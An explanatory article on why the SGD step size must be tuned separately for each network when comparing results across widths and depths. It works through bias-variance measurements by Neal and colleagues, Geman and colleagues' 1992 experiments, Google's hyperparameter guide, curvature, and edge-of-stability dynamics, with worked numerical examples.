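# Why the step size must be tuned for each network when comparing SGD results across network sizes

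## Stochastic gradient descent, step size and network size

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a standard method for training neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs match the correct answers on a set of examples. How far the weights move at each change depends on the step size, a number the experimenter chooses before training. The best step size can differ from one network to the next, which complicates comparisons between network sizes. A large network may beat a small one because it is larger, or only because the chosen step size suited it better.

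### The update rule

Write θ for all the weights together. A loss function gives a number for how wrong the network's output is on one example, such as the squared distance from the correct answer. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, and a small enough move against it lowers the loss. Plain gradient descent averages the gradient over all N training examples before each move. SGD draws a random batch of B examples and averages over those alone:

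Gₜ = (1/B) · (sum of the gradients of the B examples at θₜ)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η Gₜ

Here η is the step size, also called the learning rate, and B is the batch size. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) use both "step size" and "learning rate" for η in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, but each update takes more computation. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains that a proportionally larger step does not always make up for the extra computation, because the theorems that guarantee convergence limit the step size, and this limit need not rise in proportion to the batch size.

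Most practitioners add momentum, a running sum of past gradients that decays by a factor m at each update. In PyTorch's *SGD*, the implementation in a widely used software library, the rule is

Vₜ₊₁ = m Vₜ + Gₜ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η Vₜ₊₁

If the gradient stays at a constant value G, the running sum approaches G/(1 − m). With m = 0.9, the value in all of Neal and colleagues' SGD experiments, each update eventually moves the weights ten times as far as it would without momentum, so a step size is hard to interpret without knowing the momentum. Some other libraries multiply the gradient by η before adding it to the running sum, which gives the same updates unless η changes during training.

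### Width, depth and the starting weights

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The width n is the number of units in a layer, and the depth is the number of layers. For example, a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can sort the 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset into ten classes. Counting one threshold per unit, this network has 795n + 10 adjustable numbers, which is 79,510 at width 100 and almost eight million at width 10,000.

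Training starts from random weights, and their spread has to suit the width. If a unit sums n inputs and the weights have the same variance at every width, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to n. Weights with variance proportional to 1/n cancel that growth. PyTorch's default, which Neal and colleagues used, draws each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, giving a variance of 1/(3n). In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) instead drew the starting weights from one fixed interval per task, −0.2 to 0.2 in one set of experiments, however many hidden units the network had. So a modern comparison meant to vary only the width usually varies the starting weights too, and few people object to this.

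### Three sets of data, and many runs

Experimenters split their data into three sets. They fit the weights on the training set, choose settings such as the step size on the validation set, and keep the test set for the final measurement. If they chose the step size on the test set, they would be selecting partly for chance success on those examples, and the reported error would be too low.

Results also vary by chance with the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, changing only the seed. After 64 epochs the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. When Jordan split the test set in half,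 the quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, so nearly all of the spread came from the finite test set rather than real differences in quality. After only 4 epochs, however, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, and runs that did well on one half tended to do well on the other. As Jordan raised the step size, real differences between runs appeared at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

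Fixing one source of randomness only slightly reduces the variation in loss between runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs of a language model with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation in loss of about 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied. It was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied.

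By a standard formula, detecting a true difference Δ between two configurations at 5% significance and 80% power takes about 15.7 σ²/Δ² runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this to reinforcement-learning post-training of AI models, a noisy setting with σ of about 5 percentage points. Detecting a five-point gain there takes 16 seeds per configuration, and a two-point gain takes about 99. Results for image classifiers vary far less between seeds. With Jordan's σ of 0.15 points, detecting a difference of 0.1 points would take only about 36 runs of each network.

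### Curvature and sharpness

Suppose a network has a single weight w and the loss L(w) = ½aw², a valley with its bottom at w = 0. The slope at w is aw, and the curvature a is the rate at which the slope changes with w. A larger a means a narrower, steeper valley. A gradient step with step size η changes w to w − ηaw = (1 − ηa)w, so each step multiplies the displacement from the bottom by the same factor, 1 − ηa.

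*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur et al., 2021) illustrates this with curvatures of 20 and 1. In the steep valley, where a = 20, each step at η = 0.09 multiplies the weight's distance from the bottom by −0.8, so the weight jumps across the valley but lands closer to the bottom each time. At η = 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and every jump lands farther away. In the shallow valley, where a = 1, both step sizes converge, but slowly. After ten steps at 0.09, the weight still has 39% of the distance to go. A step size of 1/a reaches the bottom in one step, which means 0.05 for the steep valley and 1 for the shallow one.

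In a network with many weights, the Hessian takes the place of a. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one entry for each pair of weights. The one-weight analysis applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, at least near the current weights, and the corresponding eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. All directions share one step size η, so the direction with the largest curvature limits the step size for all the others.

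Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, as in *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), and a flat minimum is a solution with low sharpness. Cohen and colleagues note that earlier authors often used "sharpness" for quantities connected with performance on new data, but they claim no such connection for the eigenvalue. For SGD, *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes batch sharpness, a variant that averages the curvature over batches. When the loss is not quadratic, the Hessian changes as the weights move, so a network's sharpness depends on how far training has gone and the path it took.

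### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

Test error alone does not show why a network does badly. Its outputs might be wrong in the same way every time, or they might swing widely with the particular examples in the training set. Bias and variance separate these two failures. Imagine repeating the whole procedure many times, each time with a fresh training set and a fresh seed, and write h(x) for the resulting prediction on an input x. For squared error, Neal and colleagues give the decomposition as

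expected error = noise + bias + variance

bias = average over x of ‖E[h(x)] − ȳ(x)‖²

variance = average over x of E‖h(x) − E[h(x)]‖²

where E is the average over the repetitions and ȳ(x) is the average correct answer for x. The noise is the error that even a perfect predictor would make. Say the correct answer is 1. Three training runs that predict 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have a bias of 0.09 and a variance of about 0.007. Three that predict 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6 have no bias and a variance of 0.24.

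The variance has two parts. The first is the spread between seeds on a fixed training set, averaged over training sets. The second is the spread between training sets that remains after averaging over seeds. The decomposition is exact only for squared error. For classification, Neal and colleagues prove only that the proportion of wrong classifications is at most four times the expected squared error.

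The traditional expectation is that a bigger model has less bias and more variance. Geman and colleagues wrote in a widely quoted sentence: "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance." Nearest-neighbour prediction, which averages the answers of the k most similar training examples, illustrates this. With k = 1, the prediction follows the data closely and changes whenever the nearest example does. With k equal to the size of the training set, the prediction is the same overall average for every input, which is very stable but mostly wrong. In linear regression with p parameters, N examples and noise variance σ², the variance at the training inputs is exactly pσ²/N, which grows with every added parameter as long as p does not exceed N. If bias falls quickly at first and then levels off while variance keeps rising, test error follows a U-shaped curve as the model grows, and a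 model of intermediate size is best.

Large neural networks often do not follow this U-shaped curve. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) described "double descent", in which test error falls, rises, and then falls again once the model is big enough to fit its training data exactly. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) measured bias and variance separately and found that bias fell steadily with width, while variance rose and then fell. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the bias-variance decomposition still holds, but the assumption that variance must keep rising does not. Double descent is not specific to neural networks, since *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces it with simple linear models. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep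 Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), studies that scale up language models generally do not observe it.

The shape of the variance curve has to be measured, because test error alone does not reveal it. Test error can keep falling while variance rises, because bias may fall faster (Neal's thesis, *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, 2019).

### One step size or ten?

All these quantities depend on both the network and the procedure that trained it. E[h(x)] is an average over the predictors that training produces, and a different step size η can produce different predictors. An experimenter who plots variance against width has therefore chosen how to set η at each width, perhaps without noticing.

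In 1992, Geman and colleagues used the same step size for every network size in each experiment. They trained with the full training set at every update, which is plain gradient descent rather than SGD, but the problem is the same. On artificial data, they used a step size of 0.05 and 3,000 updates for every network, up to 15 hidden units. On handwritten digits, they used a step size of 0.1 for every network, up to 24 hidden units, but chose the number of updates that gave the lowest total error for each size. Variance on the digits mostly rose with network size, as they expected, though it dipped among the largest networks. They suspected that convergence problems and their early stopping had made the result less clear.

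Suppose an experimenter trains ten networks with widths from 10 to 10,000, using the same data, batch size and momentum. In a fixed-step comparison, all ten also use the same η, say 0.01. Differences in η then cannot explain differences in the results, but 0.01 may be close to ideal at one width and poor at another, so a bump in the error curve may only reflect a width that 0.01 does not suit. In a tuned-step comparison, the experimenter searches for the best η for each network on the validation set. If the search is thorough, each network performs about as well as SGD can make it. However, width and step size now change together, so the results no longer show the effect of width at a given η.

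Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, part of a guide that its five authors describe as their opinion, classes the learning rate, or step size, as a "nuisance" setting. When networks with different numbers of hidden layers are compared, it says, the learning rate must be optimized separately for each one to make the comparison fair. The guide also warns that the more such settings one tries to tune, the greater the risk of tuning some of them badly and drawing the wrong conclusion.

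## The argument for tuning and the experiment behind it

Neal and colleagues repeated Geman and colleagues' 1992 measurements with modern networks. In one experiment, variance fell as the network grew if they tuned the step size for each width, but fell and then rose again if they used the same step size for every width.

Earlier results already gave some reason to doubt the older conclusion that variance rises with network size. Neal's thesis, *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, points out that the dip in variance among Geman and colleagues' larger networks covers roughly the last two-thirds of their graph for handwritten digits. On an artificial task without noise, variance was already falling between 7 and 15 hidden units.

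### One hundred training examples

Neal and colleagues first used the full MNIST training set, where bias and variance both fell as width increased. They then cut the training set to 100 examples as a stress test. Having less data increases variance, and it also makes even a modest network very large relative to its data. A network with 100 hidden units already has about 795 parameters for every training example.

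All these networks had one hidden layer. To imitate drawing a fresh training set many times, the experimenters made 50 bootstrap sets, each with 100 examples picked at random, with replacement, from the original 100. Because some examples repeat, a bootstrap set has only about 63 different ones on average. At each width they trained one network per bootstrap set and computed bias and variance from the 50 networks' predictions on the test images. They left out weight decay, dropout and data augmentation, which are common ways to reduce overfitting and might have reduced the variance.

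They chose the step size for each width by random search, keeping the one that did best on a validation set. The search runs stopped after 1,000 epochs, but the final runs continued to 10,000, long after the networks had learned to classify every training example correctly.

With these step sizes, bias and variance both fell with width, and test error followed a similar trend. When every width used a step size of 0.01 instead, variance followed a U-shaped curve and bias no longer fell steadily. In an earlier version of the paper, Neal and colleagues write, "we are not claiming that variance decreases with width regardless of step size." They claim only that it decreases when the experimenter tunes the step size, as practitioners usually do.

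Two details of the procedure slightly weaken the tuned result. The search found the best step size for a run of 1,000 epochs, but the reported runs lasted 10,000. A small step size that was still behind at 1,000 epochs might have performed best by 10,000. Also, a second random search could pick different step sizes, but the 99% confidence intervals around the bias and variance curves omit this uncertainty because they treat the chosen step sizes as fixed.

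### The argument, step by step

Neal and colleagues explain the U-shaped curve and defend tuning in one paragraph of an appendix. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. Good test accuracy depends on a step size that suits the noise in SGD. For this they cite Keskar and colleagues (2017) on large batches and sharp minima, Smith and colleagues (2018) on raising the batch size instead of lowering the step size, and Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) on the minima that SGD finds.
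2. Networks of different sizes have different loss landscapes and different gradient noise. They cite nothing for this.
3. One shared step size is therefore good for some widths and bad for others, which explains the U-shaped curve at 0.01. They infer this from the first two premises.
4. A comparison of network sizes should hold constant how well the step size suits each network, and not the step size itself. This is a judgement about experimental design, and they present it as one: this control "makes much more sense" to them.

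Conclusion: the experimenter should tune the step size separately for each network.

The third premise does not quite follow from the first two, because two networks can have different landscapes and different noise but the same best step size. The argument works only if the best step size changes with width, and by enough to affect the results. Neal and colleagues cite evidence that it often does not. They report that Park and colleagues (2019) found a constant step size to be equivalent to an optimal one, as long as the networks are not too big. If so, the argument for tuning applies mostly to very wide networks.

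Neal and colleagues could have checked the third premise directly, because they plot the step size their search found at each width. If a poorly suited step size explains the U-shaped curve, the widths with high variance at a step size of 0.01 should be the ones whose best step size is far from 0.01. They do not discuss whether this is so.

### A worked example with three widths

Some invented numbers show how a shared step size can produce almost any trend. Suppose a narrow, a medium and a wide network can reach test errors of 12%, 10% and 9%, and that their best step sizes are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Suppose also that a poorly chosen step size adds to the error according to

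error = best error + 4 × d²

where d is the distance from the best step size in decades, or factors of ten. At a shared step size of 0.01, the narrow network is one decade from its best value and has an error of 12 + 4 = 16%. The medium network is at its best value, so its error stays at 10%. The wide network is one decade off in the other direction, with an error of 9 + 4 = 13%.

| Step size | Narrow | Medium | Wide |
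|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for all | 12% | 14% | 25% |
| 0.01 for all | 16% | 10% | 13% |
| 0.001 for all | 28% | 14% | 9% |
| Tuned for each | 12% | 10% | 9% |

An experimenter who uses a step size of 0.1 for all three networks would conclude that wider networks are much worse. One who uses 0.01 would find a U-shaped curve and recommend the medium width. One who uses 0.001 would rank the networks correctly but would put the wide network's advantage over the narrow one at 19 percentage points, when it is really 3.

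This problem arises only because the networks have different best step sizes. If all three did best at 0.01 and the experimenter used 0.1, the errors would be 16%, 14% and 13%. Each would be too high by the same amount, so the comparison would still be sound.

The size of the penalty also matters. If the 4 in the formula is changed to a number c, the errors at a shared step size of 0.01 become 12 + c, 10 and 9 + c, so the wide network looks worse than the medium one only if c is greater than 1. Neal and colleagues tuned the step size in the small-data experiment because they thought that more data makes networks less sensitive to it, which amounts to a smaller c.

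Tuning has to be fairly precise to help. With the original penalty, missing the wide network's best step size by a factor of about three (half a decade) raises that network's error by one point, which is enough to erase its advantage over the medium network.

### What tuning does to bias and variance separately

The example deals with total error, but Neal and colleagues were studying variance. Validation error includes both bias and variance, so the step size that minimizes it may not have the lowest variance. Suppose that at some width one step size gives a bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.02, and another gives a bias of 0.03 and a variance of 0.05. The search will pick the second because its total error is lower (0.08 versus 0.12), even though its variance is more than twice as high. Neal and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, and they describe their question as how variance changes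 with size at the points of low validation error.

A little calculus separates the effect of width from the effect of the step size. Write η*(n) for the best step size at width n. In a tuned-step comparison, the variance changes with width at the rate

∂Var/∂n + (∂Var/∂η) · (dη*/dn)

The first term is the effect of width at a fixed step size, and the second is the effect of the step size changing with width. Bias and total error each have two such terms. But total error is at its minimum at the best step size, so a slight change in η barely affects it, and its second term is zero. Comparing total error at tuned step sizes therefore measures the effect of width alone, at least for small changes in width.

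If a search minimizes the expected squared error exactly, the second terms for bias and variance must add to zero. Neither term has to be zero, but if one is positive, the other must be negative. Changes in the step size could therefore explain why bias or variance fell, but not why both did.

### Scientific, nuisance and fixed hyperparameters

The fourth premise is about what a fair comparison holds constant, and Google's tuning guide has a more general vocabulary for this. A hyperparameter is any setting that the experimenter chooses before training, such as the step size or the number of layers. The guide's authors sort hyperparameters by their role in a given experiment:

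- A scientific hyperparameter is one whose effect the experimenter wants to measure.
- A nuisance hyperparameter is one that the experimenter has to optimize separately for each value of the scientific hyperparameter, because the comparison would otherwise be unfair.
- A fixed hyperparameter keeps one value throughout, and the conclusions may not hold at other values.

In their example of comparing networks with different numbers of hidden layers, the number of layers is the scientific hyperparameter, and the learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter because its best value generally depends on the architecture. The activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies, can stay fixed if earlier experiments showed that the best choice does not depend on depth, or if the experimenter is content with a conclusion that applies only to that function. Otherwise it is another nuisance hyperparameter.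 In the simplest design, the experimenter runs a separate search for each number of layers and compares the best trial from each.

An experimenter rarely has the resources to tune everything. The guide recommends fixing a nuisance hyperparameter when the resulting caveats are less of a burden than tuning it would be. Fixing it does more harm the more it interacts with the scientific hyperparameter. The guide gives the example of weight decay, whose best strength typically depends on model size, so comparing model sizes at a single strength would not be very informative.

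They also give a reason to treat the step size differently from width or depth. The number of layers affects how much computation it takes to train and run a model, so people care about it for its own sake. The step size usually doesn't affect the computation per update, and nobody has a prior reason to prefer 0.01 to 0.03. This argument supports the fourth premise better than anything in the appendix by Neal and colleagues, who mostly just state a preference.

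In the small-data experiment, width was the scientific hyperparameter, the step size was a nuisance hyperparameter, and momentum was fixed at 0.9, so strictly the result holds only for that momentum. This probably matters little, because a momentum of m multiplies the eventual effect of each gradient by 1/(1 − m), and a search over step sizes can make up for much of a badly chosen momentum.

However, the guide assumes that the reader wants the best-performing model. Someone who wants to know why variance changes with width may have a different goal, and could reasonably treat the step size as a second scientific hyperparameter, reporting results for every combination of width and step size, as in the first three rows of the table above.

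### A control chosen partly for its result

Neal's thesis gives another reason for tuning. Bias falls as width increases when the step size is tuned for each network, but it does not fall steadily when every network uses a step size of 0.01. Neal takes the fall in bias as a sign that the networks' effective capacity is growing.

It makes sense to check whether bias rises with width. A wider network with one hidden layer can compute anything a narrower one can, since the extra units can have outgoing weights of zero. If bias still rises with width, training is failing to use the extra capacity, and the experiment is weak evidence about the effects of capacity.

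An experimenter who rejects any set-up in which bias does not fall is bound to report that bias falls. This is a problem because falling bias is half of the main finding, that bias and variance both fall.

The appeal to falling bias weakens the case for tuning, but only to a limited extent. The search picked step sizes by validation error, not bias, and anyone could commit to that rule before seeing a bias curve. In the earlier version of the paper, Neal and colleagues defended tuning simply as normal practice, which does not depend on how the experiment turned out. And near the best step size, a small change that lowers bias raises variance, so favouring low bias would tend to work against the other half of the finding.

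Experimenters can also hold things other than step size constant, such as training accuracy. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) reports an experiment with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. At each width, the experimenters trained eight networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. During training, wider networks learned faster and had higher variance. But at the same training accuracy, measured on the combined predictions of the eight, the wider networks consistently had lower variance. The conclusion about variance therefore depended on a choice unrelated to tuning the step size.

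### Shared step sizes on the full datasets

Neal and colleagues tuned the step size in only a small part of their work. On the full MNIST training set, they used a step size of 0.1 for every width and trained for 500 epochs. On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they used 0.005 for every width and trained for 150 epochs. Variance fell with width on all three datasets, apart from a hump at small widths in some graphs. Stopping training early did not change the trend.

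They also split the variance into its two parts by training 100 networks at each width, with 10 random seeds on each of 10 training sets. Once the networks were large enough, the spread between seeds fell with width, while the spread between training sets rose slowly and then levelled off. In their 2019 workshop version, Neal and colleagues add that these large networks have much lower total variance than small ones, and that most of this remaining variance comes from the training sets.

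So the claim that variance can fall with width does not depend on tuning alone. But Neal and colleagues' argument against the U-shaped curve also applies to these results. If a shared step size can create a false rise in variance, it can also exaggerate a fall, as in the 0.001 row of the table above. In response, they cite a finding by Park and colleagues that they say fits well with their own use of one step size in almost all of their experiments. This is reasonable if the finding covers their networks and datasets, but they did not check this by tuning the step size on the full datasets. In the earlier version of their paper, they thought much larger networks would probably show rising variance eventually on the full data too.

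Neal et al. report results for both a shared step size and a tuned one in only one experiment. There, the shared step size did not give falling variance, and the main text shows the tuned version. Their explanation, that small datasets make performance more sensitive to the step size, is plausible, but readers would have more confidence in the full-data results if both designs were reported there too. In a blog post about the work, Neal describes the findings as robust to many experimental details, such as the optimizer and the stopping criterion. He includes the small MNIST experiment among the results without mentioning that this one depends on the step size.

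### The same trend without batch noise

The first premise is about noise in SGD. Neal and colleagues repeated the small-data experiment with plain full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise, and variance again fell with width. It also fell with LBFGS, which uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss and adjusts its steps accordingly. Batch noise therefore cannot be the only reason wider networks have lower variance.

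This does not refute the argument for tuning, since the step size matters even without noise. In the one-weight valley of the previous section, which had no randomness, a step size of 0.09 converged and 0.11 diverged. But Neal and colleagues state the first premise too narrowly. It would be safer to say that good test accuracy depends on a step size that suits the network, whether because of noise or curvature. The full-batch experiment also leaves open whether a shared step size would produce a U-shaped variance curve without noise.

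Their mathematical analysis does not explain that curve either. It starts from linear regression with more weights than examples. Let p be the number of weights, N the number of examples, X the matrix of training inputs (one per row) and Y the vector of answers. Gradient descent changes the weights only along directions that the training inputs span. In every other direction, the weights keep their random starting values. With starting weights θ₀, training converges to

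θ̂ = P⊥θ₀ + (XᵀX)⁺XᵀY

Here P⊥ keeps only the directions that the training inputs do not span, and the superscript + marks a pseudo-inverse, which stands in for the inverse when a matrix does not have one. If the starting weights have variance 1/p and the noise in the answers has variance σ², the variance of the prediction at an input x is

(1/p)‖P⊥x‖² + σ² xᵀ(XᵀX)⁺x

The first term comes from the random starting weights and shrinks as p grows, provided that the length of x does not grow too. The second term comes from the noise in the training answers. Its average over the training inputs is rσ²/N, where r is the number of independent directions in those inputs. Since r cannot exceed N, this term stops growing once there are more weights than examples, whereas in a smaller linear model it is pσ²/N, which grows with p.

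The step size η does not appear in these formulas. Any step size below the stability limit gives the same θ̂ after enough training, so in this model comparisons with fixed and tuned step sizes would give identical results. The analysis can therefore explain why variance falls with width, but not why it stopped falling when every network used a step size of 0.01.

The linear model leaves out two obvious possibilities. A real network has many different solutions, and different step sizes may lead to different ones. Some of the networks may also not have finished training. In a direction with curvature λ, gradient descent with step size η and no momentum leaves a fraction (1 − ηλ)^T of the initial distance after T updates. With λ = 0.01 and η = 0.01, 37% of the distance remains after 10,000 updates. With η = 0.1, only about 0.005% remains. If widths differ in their curvature, a shared step size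 could leave some networks much less finished than others. Neal's thesis offers some evidence against this second explanation, since it reports that the overall trends do not depend on how long training continues after the training error has converged. However, that statement is about the experiments in general, not specifically the runs with step size 0.01.

### Depth, where the step size is not the only problem

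Neal and colleagues also varied the number of layers and ran into problems that a better step size could not be expected to fix. Very deep networks can be hard to train because the gradient shrinks or grows as it passes back through the layers. If each layer multiplies the gradient by 0.9, about 12% remains after 20 layers and less than a billionth after 200. A single step size cannot suit both the first and the last layer of such a network.

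They kept the width at 100, went up to 200 layers, and trained every network to the same training loss of 0.00005, so that differences in training loss could not affect the comparison. Then they tried three designs:

- **Plain networks.** Beyond 20 layers, these took very long to reach the target loss. Test error was lowest at only 3 layers, and bias did not fall steadily with depth. Variance rose roughly in proportion to depth.
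- **Networks with skip connections**, which carry a signal past every two layers and add it back in afterwards. The lowest test error moved out to 21 layers, but test accuracy still varied by more than one percentage point between 25 and 100 layers. Bias, variance and test error all fell at first and then rose.
- **Networks with dynamical isometry**, a choice of starting weights such that a small change in the input produces an equally large change in the output, whatever its direction. Bias fell steadily with depth and variance rose slowly. Test error went up by only about 0.1 percentage points between 25 and 200 layers.

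An experimenter who had tried only plain networks would have concluded that depth beyond a few layers is very harmful. Most of that harm came from deep plain networks being hard to train.

Neal and colleagues preferred the third design, partly because test error hardly changed with depth and partly because it was the only one in which bias fell steadily. The first reason has the same weakness as in the width experiment, and it is more serious here. If a nearly flat error curve is taken as the sign of a well-controlled experiment, any real harm from depth will look like a failure of control. But they also had independent grounds for the choice, because earlier work had identified the training problems of deep networks and developed dynamical isometry to address them. The design does not work with ReLU, the activation function that sets negative values to zero, so they used the smooth tanh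 function instead. Their best network of this kind was about 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the best one with skip connections.

Variance rose at large depths in all three designs, so the direction of the effect seems fairly reliable, but how fast it rose depended heavily on the design.

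## How curvature and gradient noise determine the best step size

Neal and colleagues' argument for tuning holds only if different networks have different best step sizes. In a model with a single weight, the best step size depends on the curvature of the loss and the noise in the gradient. Two networks could differ in either, so their best step sizes could differ too.

### A valley with a noisy gradient

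Take the one-weight valley from the first section and write λ for its curvature, so that the loss is L(w) = ½λw². The exact gradient at w is λw. SGD estimates it from a random batch, which adds an error ξ that averages zero. If the gradients of single examples have variance σ², the error for a batch of B examples has variance σ²/B. One update is then

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η(λwₜ + ξₜ) = (1 − ηλ)wₜ − ηξₜ

The noise averages to zero, so each update still multiplies the expected distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. This expected distance shrinks if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires 0 < ηλ < 2, so the stability limit is η = 2/λ.

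The limit is 2 for a valley with λ = 1 and 0.5 for one with λ = 4. At a step size of 0.6, the factor is 0.4 in the shallow valley, so about 1% of the distance remains after five updates. In the steep valley the factor is −1.4, so after five updates the weight is more than five times as far from the minimum as it was at the start.

Below the limit, the noise still prevents the weight from settling at the bottom. To find out how far away it stays, square both sides of the update and take the average:

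E[wₜ₊₁²] = (1 − ηλ)² E[wₜ²] + η²σ²/B

After many updates the average square stops changing. Setting the two averages equal gives E[w²] = ησ²/(Bλ(2 − ηλ)), and multiplying by λ/2 turns this into a loss:

remaining loss = ησ²/(2B(2 − ηλ))

More training cannot reduce this loss. At small step sizes it is close to ησ²/(4B), so halving the step size reduces it as much as doubling the batch size. The loss grows without bound as the step size approaches the stability limit. With λ = 1 and σ²/B = 1, the loss is 0.026 at η = 0.1, 0.21 at η = 0.6 and 9.5 at η = 1.9.

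### Speed against noise

A very small step size leaves little noise, but the run may end before the weight gets near the bottom. If the loss starts at L₀, the expected loss after T updates is

(1 − ηλ)²ᵀ · L₀ + [1 − (1 − ηλ)²ᵀ] · remaining loss

The first term is what is left of the starting loss, and the second is the loss added by gradient noise. Raising η towards 1/λ shrinks the first term but increases the second. The table gives the expected loss after 20 updates if both valleys start at a loss of 50 and σ²/B = 1.

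| Step size | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 0.062 | 0.083 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | over 35 million |

The best step size is about 0.20 for the shallow valley and 0.057 for the steep one, both roughly a tenth of the stability limit. With these step sizes, the steep valley has the lower loss, 0.018 compared with 0.062. At a shared step size of 0.2, the steep valley has the higher loss. At a shared step size of 0.05, its loss is about 300 times lower than the shallow valley's, mostly because the weight in the shallow valley has not had time to reach the bottom.

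The best step size also depends on gradient noise and run length. Without noise, it would be 1/λ. In the shallow valley, a batch one hundred times smaller would lower the best step size from 0.20 to about 0.10, and a run ten times as long would lower it to about 0.028. The effect of run length adds to the worry that Neal and colleagues' step-size searches were too short for their final runs, though the effect may have been weaker in their experiments than in the model. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, point out that if the correct answers contain no noise, the gradient noise vanishes at a minimum that fits every training example exactly. In that case, SGD eventually reaches zero loss with any stable step size.

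The model describes only the training loss, not the test error. Its loss has a single minimum, so the step size cannot affect which solution training finds.

### Batches that differ in curvature

The model also assumes that every batch has the same curvature. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which this is false. One training example has the loss ½w² and another has 3/2 · w², and each update uses one of them, chosen with equal probability, with a step size of 1. The first example multiplies w by 0, and the second multiplies it by −2. Almost every run soon lands exactly on zero, but the average of w² doubles at each update because of the few runs that have drawn only the second example.

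The stability limit for the average square is easy to work out. Let v be the variance in curvature between examples, so that the curvature of a batch has variance v/B. Each update multiplies the average square by (1 − ηλ)² + η²v/B, which is below 1 only if

η < 2λ/(λ² + v/B)

In the example, λ = 2 and v = 1, so the limit is 0.8 for single-example batches and 1.0 for the full average. With large batches, the limit approaches the usual 2/λ. With very small batches, it is about 2λB/v, proportional to the batch size, so noise rather than average curvature sets the limit. Schmid and Murray also conclude, from a more general analysis, that differences in curvature between batches lower the limit.

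Meterez and colleagues tested how well a quadratic model describes a language model with 150 million parameters. At every tenth of the training run, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation around the current weights and continued training on the approximation. At a batch size of 64 sequences, the approximation made halfway through training failed almost at once, while the one made at 90% predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for another 8.4% of the training budget. They also estimated curvatures over a range of about six orders of magnitude. If the largest curvature λ limits the step size η to 2/λ, then along a direction with a millionth of that curvature, each update covers at most two millionths of the remaining distance to the minimum.

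### Curvature that responds to the step size

Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the curvature λ of a real network depends on the step size η used to train it. We have assumed so far that the experimenter could measure λ once and use it to choose η.

"Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability" reports experiments with full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. With squared error and a very small step size of 2/600, the sharpness rose through almost the whole run. This rise is called progressive sharpening. At a step size of 0.01, the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η = 200. The weights then swung back and forth in growing jumps along the direction of greatest curvature, and the loss spiked about 215 updates later.

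In the one-weight model, training would start to diverge at this point. Instead, the loss soon started falling again, though unevenly, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this behaviour the edge of stability and reproduced it in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a transformer. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 updates, the sharpness rose again and stopped near 300.

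*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) summarizes Damian and colleagues' explanation of why the swings stop growing in a network. In a quadratic valley, the curvature is the same everywhere, so swings that start growing keep growing. In a network, the curvature varies, and large swings push the weights towards places where the valley is wider. The sharpness then falls below 2/η, the swings shrink, and progressive sharpening starts again.

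Curvature can increase several hundredfold during training. Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 in tiny steps that closely followed the smooth path of steepest descent. The sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6, which lowered the stability limit on the step size from about 0.32 to 0.0009. Gradient descent would have needed at least 16,622 updates to stay stable for the whole run, but with a step size of 0.16 it finished in 329.

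An architecture therefore has no single stability limit, because 2/λ is the limit for one set of weights and the step size affects which weights the network reaches. Knowing the sharpness is also not enough to choose the step size. Cohen and colleagues tried the traditional advice of resetting η to 1/λ at each update, and it performed much worse than keeping η at 1/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial sharpness.

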